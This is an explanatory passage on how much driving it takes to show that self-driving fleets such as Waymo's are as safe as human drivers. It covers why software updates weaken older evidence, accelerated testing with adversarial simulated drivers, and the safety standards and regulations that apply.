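Deaths are rarer still. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation study *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it kills no more people than human drivers do. They used the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet's true death rate is *r* per mile, its chance of driving *m* miles without a death is about *e*^(−*rm*). The fleet passes the test when that chance would be at most 5% for a fleet as dangerous as human drivers:

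$$e^{-rm}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad m=\frac{\ln 20}{r}=\frac{3.0}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\ \text{million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, the distance required if there are no deaths. The requirement rises to about 435 million miles with one death and 578 million with two. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving the first 275 million miles without a death, so a death in that distance wouldn't show that the fleet was dangerous.

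Estimating the death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes much more driving. A fleet would have to record about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't establish safety before a fleet goes into service.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles shouldn't be compared directly with the 275 million, because that figure is based on the national average, which counts deaths on all roads, including freeways, whereas crash comparisons for a fleet count the vehicles involved. On the surface streets that Teoh and colleagues studied, human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to pass the same test.

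Waymo had no fatal crashes in the IIHS period, but a fleet as dangerous as local human drivers would also have had about a one-in-three chance of having none over 50 million miles. Over 271 million miles, the human rate would give about six fatal crashes. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, but it had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death. If all three were fatal, a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven enough to show whether its cars reduce deaths. The evidence that they prevent serious injuries is much stronger, and it is reasonable to expect fewer deaths too, but that is an inference from less severe crashes.

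### Why an update weakens old evidence

All of these calculations assume that the fleet's crash rate stays the same as the miles accumulate. Waymo pools every software release in its safety figures, partly because splitting the miles by release would leave too few in each group. But a new release can introduce faults. The school-bus fault appeared only with the August 2025 release, so earlier evidence was no guide to how the cars would behave around buses afterwards.

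That release reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, and Waymo began replacing it about seven weeks later, on 5 November. Waymo says its fleet now drives millions of miles a week. If it drove three million a week during that period, the release covered about 21 million miles. At the rates on Waymo's safety page, human drivers would have about 79 injury crashes over that distance, including four or five with a serious injury or death, and about 0.5 fatal crashes. Seven weeks of data would therefore show whether the release had doubled the injury rate, but would give almost no information about deaths.

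Miles driven on earlier releases still count as evidence, because most of the software and hardware carries over, but how much they count is a judgement. Suppose each new release halves the weight of all earlier evidence, and every release drives 21 million miles. The weighted total is 21 + 10.5 + 5.25 and so on, which never exceeds 42 million miles however long the fleet runs. Showing that the current release has a death rate no higher than human drivers' would take 136 million miles. A developer who wants to rely on older miles therefore needs some evidence that updates have not changed how the car behaves in dangerous situations, for example from rerunning earlier incidents in simulation.

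### Making rare crashes common in tests

Another way to shorten the wait is to test the car in traffic that causes trouble more often than real traffic does, and then correct for the difference. Suppose that in ordinary traffic a car cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 encounters, and the planner under test crashes in 1% of those cases, or once in a million encounters. If the simulated drivers cut in dangerously once in 10 encounters instead, 100,000 encounters produce about 100 crashes. Each crash then counts for only 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001 of a crash, because the manoeuvre was a thousand times as common as in reality. The estimate is 100 × 0.001/100,000, which is again one in a million. Ordinary traffic would take 100 million encounters to produce the same 100 crashes. In general, with *p* the natural probability of a sequence of events *x* and *q* its probability in the test,

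$$\Pr(\text{crash})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{crash}}(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

It is hard to choose *q*, that is, which driver should do what, and when. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used deep RL to train the surrounding drivers to make these choices. Dangerous moments are rare, so they removed the steps in which nothing dangerous could happen and joined the remaining ones, much as Gigaflow discards uninformative steps.

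They then tested a real automated car on a highway track and an urban track, where it had to respond to vehicles simulated in its software. The adversarial drivers sped up the evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Estimating a car's crash rate can therefore take days instead of decades, so each new software release can have its own estimate.

However, the estimate is unbiased only if *p* describes real traffic correctly. If dangerous cut-ins are three times as common in reality as in the model, the true crash rate from them is three times the estimate. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, addressed this problem by building simulated traffic that reproduces the crash rates and crash types seen in recordings of real roads. Situations missing from the model get no weight, so a simulation without floods, closed lanes or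 school buses would not have revealed any of the faults behind Waymo's recalls.

### What standards and regulators require

No widely used standard requires hundreds of millions of miles without a death. UL 4600, a voluntary US standard first published in 2020, calls for the developer to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a specific use. The standard covers machine learning and independent assessment, but it doesn't set a pass mark or prescribe a design. It also calls for the developer to update the argument when the system changes or when data from the road contradict it.

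ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards from a system that is working as built. A camera network that fails to recognise a pedestrian at dusk has no broken part, so standards written for electronic faults don't cover it. Developers have to look for the situations that make such limits dangerous, including ones nobody has listed yet, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles, including how to specify and check training data, test a learned component, and monitor it after release. For a policy trained by RL, the simulator and the reward do much of what labelled data do in supervised learning, so a safety argument would have to justify both.

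The United Nations rules are binding in the countries that apply them, which don't include the United States. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways without constant supervision. It forbids them to cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, judged against a competent and careful human driver. That is a higher standard than the average driving in crash statistics, which include drunk drivers. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum has since drafted wider rules for automated driving systems, which combine an audit of the company's safety management, a safety case, track and road tests, and monitoring in service.

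US federal law does not require approval before a company puts a driverless car on the road. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts afterwards through crash reports, investigations and recalls. Since June 2025, its crash-reporting thresholds have been closer to those for human drivers, which should make comparisons easier. Teoh and colleagues still want companies to report mileage by month and place, and to say whether a human was supervising.

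States can go further. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes stricter safety criteria for permits, standards for remote staff, wider data reporting and a power to keep driverless cars out of an area during an emergency. The department can also restrict a permit, as it did when it banned Waymo from freeways. According to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), Waymo can return only after proving its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions.
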